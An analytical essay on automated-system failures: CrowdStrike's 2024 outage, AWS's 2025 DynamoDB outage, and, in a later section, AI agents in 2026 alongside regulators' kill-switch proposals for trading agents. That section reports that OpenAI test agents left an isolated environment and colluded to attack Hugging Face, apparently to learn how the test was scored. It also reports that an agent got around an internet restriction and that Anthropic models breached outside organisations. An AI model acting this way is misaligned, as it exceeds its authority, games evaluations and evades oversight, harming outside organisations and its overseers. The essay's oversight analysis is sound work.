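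In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, because bolts that should have held it were missing. This is the best-known failure on a MAX since its return to service, and it was unrelated to MCAS. Years of flying without an MCAS accident would be encouraging but weak evidence for the new software, because it is tested only when a sensor fails, which happens about once in ten million flight hours at the rate on earlier 737s. Reports of flights on which the sensors disagreed and MCAS stayed off would be better evidence.

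## The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages: faults that automation spread widely

The false sensor readings on the 737 MAX endangered one aircraft at a time, but a company that updates its software automatically can spread a fault to millions of machines before anyone has diagnosed it. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them ran essential services. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Hearing, 118 Congress*, Mark Green, who chaired the committee that looked into the outage, spoke of grounded flights, cancelled medical procedures and failed emergency calls.

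In October 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had an outage of more than fourteen hours in Northern Virginia. The trigger was two copies of an automatic process interfering with each other, not a faulty update. Other automatic systems then slowed the recovery.

### Twenty inputs and a rule for the twenty-first

CrowdStrike's Falcon product puts a program called a sensor on each computer to look for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New sensor code went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. New detection rules went out as data files that the existing code could read. These files did not get a staged rollout (releasing a change to a small share of machines first, and to more only if those keep working).

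In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave the sensor a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for the new detection rules listed 21 inputs, while the sensor code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, because a wildcard matches anything and the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

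One of the two rules released on 19 July required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, so it read unrelated data past the end of the list and treated it as a memory address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed. CyberScoop reported that Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, compared this to moving a chess piece to a square that doesn't exist.

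CrowdStrike had tested the new capability with 12 automated cases, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the four rules it released in March and April. A separate program, the Content Validator, checked each new rule before release against the definition, which wrongly specified 21 inputs. Running the rule on a real sensor in a laboratory would have exposed the error, and CrowdStrike now does this with every new rule.

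A simple check inside the sensor would also have prevented the crash:

position of the requested input ≤ number of inputs supplied

Here 21 is greater than 20, so the sensor would not have read the value. Like a check on orders leaving Knight's router, this check works regardless of what mistake someone made earlier. CrowdStrike added it on 25 July.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27. Computers that were switched off or offline for that whole time were not affected. The rest crashed at an average of about 109,000 a minute.

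The crashes took down whole computers because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program makes this kind of error, it can stop and restart without affecting the rest of the computer. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code can't recover this way, so the whole machine stops.

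CrowdStrike's kernel driver also loads early when a computer starts, to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. The faulty file was already on the disk, so a restarted computer could read it and crash again before downloading the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to plug in a network cable before restarting, because a wired computer gets online faster than one on Wi-Fi. If the computer still crashed, someone had to repair it by hand, and might need a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk.

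Repairing 8.5 million computers by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take more than two million hours. Some recovered on their own after restarting, and CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. Even so, Microsoft (2024) assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery. About 97 per cent of sensors were back online by 24 July and 99 per cent by 29 July, when the remaining shortfall was close to the normal weekly variation.

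Heise's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* criticised CrowdStrike for reacting too late to crashes that began almost at once. A faster reaction would have helped, but if the computers went down at a steady rate, withdrawing the file after ten minutes would still have left more than a million of them broken. Heise's other criticism, that CrowdStrike did not release the file in phases, is more serious.

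### How a staged rollout works

A staged rollout is a short algorithm:

1. Send the update to a small first group of machines, often called the canary group.
2. Wait for a set time.
3. Compare the group's health, such as the share of machines still online, with that of machines without the update.
4. If the group is worse by more than a set margin, stop and automatically restore the previous version. Otherwise, send the update to a larger group and repeat.

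If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to one in a thousand of the affected computers, it could have stopped after crashing about 8,500 instead of 8.5 million. Faults that crash only some computers are harder to catch. A fault that crashes one computer in 1,000 should cause eight or nine crashes in a first group of 8,500, but a fault that crashes one in 100,000 has only about an 8 per cent chance of causing any, so later groups need checks too.

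The wait between stages must be long enough for whatever triggers the fault to happen. Knight installed its software gradually but did not wait long enough, so the gradual installation did not expose the missed server. The 19 July fault would have appeared after a much shorter wait, since a sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it about a named pipe.

The health measure has to count missing reports as a sign of failure, because a crashed computer can't report that it has crashed. Automatic reversal can also fail if the computer must be online to receive the old version. Each machine therefore also needs a way to recover on its own, such as detecting several crashes in a row and starting without the new file.

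Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, pointed out that a similar failure had happened in 2007, when a faulty update from the security company Symantec crashed customers' computers. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, added a way to reverse them automatically and moved code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike already released its sensor code in stages. It stressed that its rule files were configuration data rather than code, but a data file can crash a computer if it makes existing code do something untested.

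### The cost of waiting

Security companies have good reason to release updates quickly. Meyers (2024) told Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that defenders need to act faster than attackers, and that CrowdStrike sends out new rules rapidly because threats keep changing. *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*, from the nonprofit security organisation CIS, warned that a sensor would become less effective over time if its updates were paused. Swalwell answered that "speed cannot come at the cost of operability".

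A hypothetical example illustrates the tradeoff between releasing a new security rule to everyone at once and releasing it in stages. Suppose a staged rollout delays the rule by four hours on 8.5 million computers, and the rule would prevent one break-in per million computers per hour. The delay would then allow 34 break-ins. If one release in 10,000 crashes every computer that receives it, releasing to everyone at once would crash an average of 850 computers per release. Limiting the crash to a first group of 8,500 computers would reduce that average to less than one.

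Waiting is better here unless a break-in does more than about 25 times as much harm as a crash. It could, since one break-in can expose a whole company's data. But averages understate the harm of a bad release, because repair staff can't attend to millions of computers at once, just as Baidu's staff could not reach a hundred stalled cars.

Delaying a rule does more harm during an active attack. If the rule would prevent 100 break-ins per million computers per hour, a four-hour delay allows 3,400 of them. A ten-minute delay allows about 140 and would still have been long enough to catch a fault like the one on 19 July. In an emergency, it makes sense to shorten the delay but still send the rule to the first group before the rest.

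CrowdStrike could have delayed the 19 July update by a few hours with very little harm to its customers. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike had last released rules of this type in April.

### How two processes emptied an address record

A program finds an online service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns numerical addresses. On the night of 19 October 2025, the DNS record for the Northern Virginia region of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, became empty. The database still existed, but programs that needed a new connection to it, including many of AWS's own services, could not find it.

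AWS changes its DNS records automatically as it adds servers or removes broken ones. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes the two programs that do this. The Planner makes plans for where to send traffic, and the Enactor puts them into effect. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor so that the others can carry on if one fails.

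Suppose the first Enactor picks up plan 100. It checks that this is newer than the plan in use, then runs into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner keeps producing plans, and the second Enactor applies plan 140 everywhere, then starts deleting much older plans. At the same moment, the first Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. The clean-up deletes plan 100 for being out of date, although it is now in use, and all the addresses disappear.

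Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The first Enactor ran its pre-action check only once, at the start, so the answer was out of date by the time the Enactor changed the record. Checking again as part of the change would have stopped the old plan, and a rule against deleting any plan in use would have kept the addresses.

The later plans could not repair the record because deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan. All three Enactors were stuck for the same reason, a common-mode failure that made the redundancy useless. AWS engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to DNS and had restored the record by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time.

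A staged rollout would not have prevented this failure on the night, because the defect was already in the system and needed only unlucky timing to trigger it. Separation between regions worked better, because customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged.

### A recovery that created more work

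The database was unavailable for less than three hours, but the wider outage lasted much longer.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the record, but the system that manages physical servers jams |
| 4:14 | Engineers restrict incoming work and begin restarting the managers |
| 5:28 | Customers can start new virtual servers again, though many requests still fail |
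| 6:52 | Monitoring detects a problem with health checks |
| 9:36 | Engineers disable automatic removal of capacity |
| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ends |

AWS rents out virtual servers, which run on physical machines. The software that manages these machines must check in with each one every few minutes to keep what AWS calls a lease on it. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but a physical machine without a lease could not accept new virtual servers.

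When DynamoDB returned, the managers tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Suppose a manager can process ten requests a second, each request expires after five minutes, and 10,000 are waiting. It completes 3,000 in time. The other 7,000 expire and rejoin the queue, where the wait is now nearly 12 minutes, so they expire again. The manager stays busy but makes no further progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

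AWS had no established procedure for this failure, and its engineers tried several other measures before they restricted new work and restarted the managers, which cleared the managers' queues. In the example, admitting 2,000 requests at a time would let every one succeed within 200 seconds, so taking in work more slowly would finish the job sooner.

### Health checks that removed working servers

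The next problem came from a safeguard for AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming requests across many servers. A health-checking system regularly tests the servers and stops using any that fail. After the managers recovered, a backlog delayed the network settings for new virtual servers. The health-checking system began using some of these servers before their settings arrived, so it reported failures even when the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy.

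Health check results kept switching between healthy and unhealthy, so equipment was repeatedly taken out of service and put back. This added to the load on the health-checking system and delayed its checks. This triggered automatic failover, which stops a load balancer from using an entire zone (a separate part of a region). Some applications then had too little capacity for their traffic. Engineers brought the working equipment back into service by turning off automatic failover.

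AWS has said it will add a "velocity control" to this safeguard to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. It did not publish the limit.

An application with ten servers might need six to carry its traffic. If a faulty check removes five, the remaining five are overloaded. If the check can remove at most two, eight keep working. But if five servers really have failed, that limit leaves three broken servers among the eight in use, and about three in eight requests fail. The right limit depends on whether a mass failure of servers is more likely than a failure of the check. The system should alert a person when it reaches the limit.

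Slowing the removals would not be enough by itself. If the system could remove one server every ten minutes, the application would fall below six servers after 50 minutes. On 20 October, engineers took two hours and 44 minutes from detecting the problem to disabling the failover. If automation could never reduce the number of servers below a set minimum, the application would be protected for as long as the diagnosis took.

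Other safeguards had similar trouble. AWS's data-warehouse service, Redshift, automatically tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired, but no replacements could start, and some customers' systems stayed unavailable until the next day. The customer support site switched to another region as planned, but an account-checking system then returned invalid responses, which locked out legitimate users. The site could bypass that system only if the system didn't respond at all. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways applies here too.

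### What changed, and whether it worked

CrowdStrike now releases detection rules to successive groups, with a wait and a health check at each stage. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical systems, or stay on a chosen version of the rules. Sensors can also detect repeated crashes, which withdrawing the file could not fix, and put the computer into safe mode without human help.

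Microsoft promised to provide guidance on safer rollouts and to reduce security companies' need to use the kernel. It discussed both with the companies in September 2024, and Security Boulevard's *After CrowdStrike Crash, Microsoft Mulls New Windows Security Tools* (2024) reported its plans to let them do more outside the kernel. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* describes further work with rival vendors on deployment in 2025. Microsoft had argued soon after the outage that a security product could already keep a small part in the kernel and read its update files outside it. With that design, the 19 July file would probably have crashed only one program, which Windows could have restarted. In July 2025 CrowdStrike still called kernel access critical, but said it would adopt alternatives that worked equally well.

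There is little public evidence of how well the changes work. CrowdStrike's account a year later lists what it built but not how many bad updates a first group caught. That number, along with how many computers each bad update reached, would be far better evidence than a period without a repeat. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had gone a decade without such an incident. At a rate of one every ten years, the company would have about an 82 per cent chance of getting through any two years without one, even if it had changed nothing.

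Eileen Haggerty of NETSCOUT, which sells monitoring products, told Euronews (2025) that continued outages at banks and large service providers suggested the industry had not changed much. Those outages had various causes, so they are poor evidence about staged rollouts.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to test how its server managers recover and to restrict incoming work based on queue length. In July 2026 the October outage was still the latest entry in AWS's list of public reports on its most serious failures. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the new limit on removing capacity has ever been triggered. AWS could test the limit without waiting for another failure by deliberately making health checks fail in a test region and counting how many working servers stay in use.

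## AI agents in 2026: late discovery, and proposals for trading kill switches

The programs that emptied Amazon's address record followed rules that engineers had written, so the engineers could later work out what each had done and why. That is harder with an AI agent, which chooses its own steps. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, connected to tools such as a web browser or a brokerage account. The model reads its goal and picks an action, ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then picks the next action.

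A fixed trading algorithm is much more predictable than an AI agent. The selling program of 6 May 2010 sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so anyone who knew the volume could calculate its next sale. An agent with the same job might be told only to sell the contracts that day without moving the price much. It could sell steadily, wait for better news or buy something else as a hedge, and it might choose differently the next day. Its owner can test it on many examples but can't work out from its code how it will behave in an unusual market.

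A language model often takes seconds to choose an action, so an AI agent is far slower than high-frequency trading software. People should therefore have a better chance of stopping an agent. In 2026 developers sometimes missed that chance because they didn't know anything was wrong.

### Days or months before anyone knew

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

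Two other cases took longer to emerge. OpenAI's agents had also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Disclosed on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
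| OpenAI's agents get into a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Six to ten weeks |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Traced by OpenAI on 20 July | Nine days from the start |

The gap for Anthropic runs to its public disclosure, and the company may have known earlier.

The attack at Hugging Face lasted three days, but OpenAI did not connect it with the test until the ninth day after it started. By then, even a perfect off-switch could only have prevented a further attack.

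METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. A person reading one message every ten seconds would need nearly five working weeks to get through all the messages and files.

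Nobody could have supervised that exchange by reading it. But OpenAI didn't need to understand the messages to know that something had gone wrong, because agents in an isolated test should not contact an outside company at all. An automatic check on connections leaving the test would have been much simpler than reviewing the messages. Knight lacked a similar check on orders leaving its router. The nature of the tests may also have delayed discovery, because people running a hacking test expect to see signs of hacking that would alarm staff almost anywhere else.

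Three cases are too few to show how long such discoveries usually take. The table doesn't include breaches that nobody has found, or any that a developer stopped within minutes and never announced.

Long pauses followed. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved a model due for release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its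 authorised scope in internal tests.

These pauses gave the developers time to look for causes and add safeguards, which a five-second trading halt is too short to allow. They were also easier to impose than a stop on agents already working for customers, because pausing a model in training doesn't strand passengers or leave trades half-finished.

### When the group misbehaves

The messages between the agents add a difficulty that a single runaway program doesn't present. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways groups of agents can fail into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way; conflict, where their goals clash; and collusion, where they cooperate in ways people don't want. The attack on Hugging Face seems closest to collusion.

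A safeguard has to look for something different in each category. Agents that collude may look harmless individually, so an investigator has to examine what passes between them. Agents can also cause harm together without communicating, if they all see the same news and make the same decision, and then there are no messages to intercept.

Financial regulators worry about controlling both single agents and the dynamics between them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cited recent incidents, without naming them, as further evidence that both are hard to control.

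### Breeden's argument

The Bank had raised the matter before the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 June Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech titled *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) at a conference of central bankers in Sintra, Portugal. She accepted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly. Agents that reacted alike to the same prompts or triggers could then amplify price swings in markets already under stress. She thought the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives had drifted from what their owners or the public wanted.

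She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does, and the arithmetic supports her. If a firm runs 100 agents and each makes one decision a minute, they make 48,000 in an eight-hour day. A person who spends 30 seconds on each can check 960, so the firm would need 50 people doing nothing else. After a few hundred harmless requests, many of those people would probably approve the next one as readily as Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 messages. Requiring approval only for large or unusual trades would be workable, but it would miss a fall caused by thousands of small sales.

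Breeden therefore thinks regulators have to ask whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. One possible remedy she listed for the Bank's research to explore was to build public policy aims into the agents' objectives. Another was guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

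Breeden offered this as a question for research, but some reports made it sound more settled. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* said the speech signalled a need for bespoke regulation, whereas she had said that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed". Still, the Bank was under pressure to do more. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that MPs on the Treasury Committee had accused it and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potential serious harm. The Bank rejected the charge in April and said it was already running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

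Bank officials were using firmer language by autumn. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported at the end of September that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wanted a kill switch before new rules arrived. In November, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

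Hall had been making a similar case since 2024, when he gave a speech about "deep trading agents" that their human colleagues might not fully understand and that might collude in ways that evade detection. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that he called for rigorous testing and said that heads of trading would be held responsible if something went wrong. Being held responsible gives them a reason to supervise an agent closely, but it doesn't help them see a danger that arises only from what other firms' agents are doing.

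### How much agents already do

In October the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of AI in British finance. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the rest of the breakdown:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
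| Support decisions under human control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm could report several kinds. The full survey had 105 responses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2 per cent is about two firms. The figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole industry. The Financial Policy Committee judged in November that agents still had only a limited role in the functions the financial system depends on. It wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority.

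Private investors may be moving faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts at the American broker Robinhood by September. It also cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 per cent of American banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. The number of accounts is a poor guide to how much money the agents control, and a single agent at a large pension fund could matter more than all the Robinhood accounts.

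Agents can cause trouble outside trading too. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November that legitimate agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs. Suppose a bank holds £10 billion of deposits and can pay out £1.5 billion at short notice. If worried customers withdraw 1 per cent of deposits an hour, the bank has 15 hours to find more cash or reassure them. If agents manage 30 per cent of the deposits and move them all out steadily over ten minutes, the £1.5 billion runs out in five minutes, even if every agent does exactly what its customer wants.

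### Four hundred sellers

Agents become dangerous to a market when they act together. Suppose 400 agents each own 1,000 shares in a company, and each has a 1 per cent chance of selling everything in any given minute. If they decide independently, about four sell each minute, and more than ten sell in the same minute only about once every six hours. If they all sell in response to the same headline, the market gets orders to sell 400,000 shares at once.

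Wang and Saxena, computer scientists at Texas A&M University, tried to measure this. They first gave a single position to three language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google and recorded how each traded it. They then put hundreds of agents that decided in the same way into a simulated market.

All three models sold their whole position after one fake headline. They did the same when given a real hoax from 2000, a false press release that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Human investors believed that release too, so the models were not unusual in being fooled. With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the simulated market in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions.

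In another test, which involved no hoax, Wang and Saxena simulated a fall the size of the one in 2010. The simulated price dropped 9.2 per cent. When they added 400 agents running a model that sold as prices fell, it dropped 17.3 per cent.

The existing US trading pause for individual stocks did not start in any of 300 simulated runs with a fake headline. Under the real rule, a fall in price may not trigger the pause if it is gradual or if it reverses within 15 seconds of reaching the limit. Two additions did work. One froze orders automatically without waiting for the language model, and the other enforced a loss limit outside the model. Both are old ideas from trading firms, but Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found no description of a stop that bypassed the model. None of the seven designs with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside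 the model.

The number 400 does not apply to a real exchange. In a market with ten times as many buyers, 400 agents of the same size would matter much less. Agents that copy one model's decisions are also more alike than those of competing firms, which would add their own data, instructions and limits. The larger crash came from agents that sell as prices fall, and agents that bought instead would presumably have made it smaller.

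A loss limit that stops an agent from taking on more risk should calm a market, but one that makes the agent sell once its losses reach a set level could destabilize it, as private investors' stop-loss orders did in 2010.

### Would different agents steady the market?

There is a good case that agents could make crashes milder. In 2010 many firms withdrew from the market just when sellers needed them. An agent instructed to buy whenever a share falls well below its estimated value would not panic, and might keep bidding. Agents can also disagree about whether to buy or sell. If 250 of the 400 agents sell 100 shares each and the other 150 buy 100 each, the market has to absorb 10,000 shares, instead of the 40,000 it would have to absorb if they all sold.

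This depends on how different the agents are, and the early evidence is discouraging. Wang and Saxena cite research in which eight language models' predictions of share prices tended to move together. They also describe work by Ross and colleagues in which language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and the more capable models acted more alike. Choosing a different supplier may therefore add less variety than it appears to.

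In a third example from their survey, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula shows what that implies. If every pair of forecasters' errors has the same correlation ρ, then n forecasters are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is about 0.68. At that correlation, a thousand would be equivalent to about 1.5. Adding more agents of the same kind hardly helps, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share.

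Two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, developed a theory of this problem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026). They treat a language model that many firms use as a shared exposure, which creates a minimum level of risk however many agents there are. Separating the agents can keep an error from spreading between them, but can't help if the fault is in the model they all use. They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the risk.

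Nagaraj and Lee's point about shared faults is convincing, and the CrowdStrike outage is a good example. Their claim about monitoring is weaker than it sounds. It concerns irreversible harm, and the proof assumes that no review can intercept the irreversible action, which is much of what it concludes. In trading, a check beforehand can often stop an order, and completed trades can sometimes be reversed, as when exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 after the flash crash. Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and their numbers illustrative.

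In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to directly compare language models with simple rule-based programs. *Project Logos* (2026) will have both manage investment portfolios under the same controlled conditions. The researchers want to know what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, and according to a BIS project poster, they will also explore ways to intervene. The work was still under way in late November, with no results to compare with those from Texas. Because the agents manage portfolios, the project may reveal more about investors who gradually move into the same assets over weeks than about a crash that lasts minutes.

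### What the switch would turn off

Breeden's phrase covers two devices. A circuit breaker would pause trading for everyone, whether or not AI had caused the fall. A kill switch would stop only particular participants, so somebody would have to identify them first.

Her condition that "faulty AI models" must have caused the meltdown would be very hard to apply in time. Regulators took almost five months to explain the flash crash, and economists still dispute the explanation. A market-wide stop would therefore have to depend on something an exchange can measure at once, such as a price or the number of shares on offer, which would make it much like the halts that exchanges already have. The single-share pause never started in the simulation, which suggests that agents might call for different thresholds.

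A kill switch aimed only at AI requires a definition of an AI order. It is unclear whether an order counts when a person places it on an agent's recommendation, which is roughly how most firms in the British survey used agents. An agent can also hand its order to an ordinary execution algorithm, and the exchange then sees only the algorithm. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee noted that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Without such records, nobody could use the switch to stop AI orders alone.

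Even a switch that stops only the intended agents could do damage. Suppose that, in one minute of a falling market, agents built on one model sell 40,000 shares and buy 50,000, while everyone else sells 60,000 and buys 40,000. Sales exceed purchases by 10,000 shares. If a regulator cuts off the model, the excess doubles to 20,000, because the agents were buying more than they sold. Before using the switch, the regulator would need to know whether the agents were net buyers or net sellers across every exchange they used.

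Switching an agent off also leaves its positions in place. A fund's agent might have bought shares and be halfway through selling futures to offset the risk. If it stops there, the fund is only half hedged in a fast-moving market. Switching off would be safe for a program that only proposes trades, but when a program has open positions, someone must decide in advance who takes over, or which simple program closes the positions and how slowly.

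The stop should not depend on the agent's cooperation. If an agent makes a decision every five minutes, a message asking it to stop could go unanswered for nearly that long, and the agent might misread it. A broker can immediately reject the agent's new orders and cancel its pending ones, whatever the agent decides.

British regulators also want to hear about smaller failures before a large one occurs. The Financial Conduct Authority said in October that its rules on reporting major incidents will also cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that Bailey has asked for better incident reporting and follow-up. Regulators could learn from incident reports that several firms' agents had made the same mistake in the same week, which no single firm would see. But a firm can report only what it has noticed,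 and OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

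## Causes the failures share, and where the comparison breaks down

The table compares thirteen failures. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, while the Uber car in Tempe had less than six seconds to recognise a pedestrian. Times start when the fault began to act, or at take-off for the two Boeing crashes. The flight times for those crashes come from *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020).

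| Case | Trigger | What made it grow | Time to serious harm | Time to stop | What stopped it | Could people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Large selling program | Sales tied to trading volume; buyers left | About 10 minutes | 13½ minutes, for futures | Probably a five-second automatic pause | Mostly: prices recovered and exchanges cancelled trades |
| Knight, 2012 | Old code on one server | Router did not count completed orders | Seconds | 45 minutes | Staff | Mostly not: over $460 million lost |
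| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Software misread a pedestrian | Discarded positions; delayed braking | 5.6 seconds | Too late | Nothing before impact | No: 1 death |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | False sensor reading | Repeated nose-down trim | 12 minutes | Too late | Nothing before impact | No: 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian 302, 2019 | False sensor reading | Repeated nose-down trim | 6 minutes | Too late | Nothing before impact | No: 157 deaths |
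| Citigroup, 2022 | Number typed in the wrong box | Dismissed warnings; unread alerts | 5 minutes | 14 minutes | Automatic blocks, then the trader | No: $48 million lost |
| Cruise, 2023 | Software misjudged where it had hit someone | Car pulled over with her underneath | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | Automatic check on wheel rotation | No: injury |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty data file | Release to all customers at once | Minutes | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, days to repair computers | Staff | Computers yes, cancelled medical procedures no |
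| Amazon, 2025 | Two copies of a process interfered | Backlogs; removal of working servers | Minutes | 14½ hours | Engineers | Service yes, lost time no |
| Waymo, 2025 | Power cut | More requests than staff could answer | 2 to 5 hours | 6 hours to suspend service, longer to clear cars | Waymo | Blocked streets yes, ambulance delay no |
| Apollo Go, 2026 | Unexplained malfunction | Over 100 cars stopped together | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No injuries reported |
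| SK Hynix contract, 2026 | Brief false price in Seoul | Forced sales | 2 minutes | Unknown | Unknown | No reversal reported |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Agents got out of an isolated test | Hundreds joined the attack | Within 3 days | 9 days to trace | OpenAI, after the attack had ended | No |

Serious harm took two seconds in one case and hours or days in others, so speed alone can't be what the failures share. Traders at the time thought high-speed trading might not have caused Knight's problem but had made it worse once it began, according to Markets Media's *Trading Sector Parses Knight Breakdown*.

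### Five candidate causes

In six of the thirteen failures, counting the two Boeing crashes separately, an automatic rule took no account of what it had already done, and the harm kept growing after the original error. The selling program in the flash crash responded to trading volume that its own sales had helped create. Knight's router kept buying after it had filled a customer's order, and MCAS trimmed the nose down again without checking whether the pilots had undone its last movement. Amazon's health checks took equipment in and out of service, which slowed the checks. Forced sales of the SK Hynix contract could lower its price, which could trigger more forced sales. This cause was absent in Tempe, where the car did too little, at CrowdStrike, which released its file once, and at Citigroup, where the algorithm carried out an order that was far too large.

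Reliance on a single input was decisive in fewer of the failures. MCAS used one sensor, the SK Hynix contract followed a price that a handful of trades could move, and one missing data feed weakened two of Citigroup's checks. But the Uber and Cruise cars had enough information from their sensors and misused it. A second input helps only if the system compares it with the first and does something safe when they disagree.

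In the flash crash, the CrowdStrike outage and the two robotaxi stoppages, many units reacted the same way, and all three of Amazon's redundant processes got stuck for the same reason. These shared reactions and faults explain the size of the failures better than they explain how the failures started. It also matters whether the units fail together or one at a time. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw, but more than four months passed between the two crashes, so regulators could have grounded the aircraft after the first. CrowdStrike's customers had no such interval, because millions of other computers already had the faulty file by the time the first failures revealed the problem.

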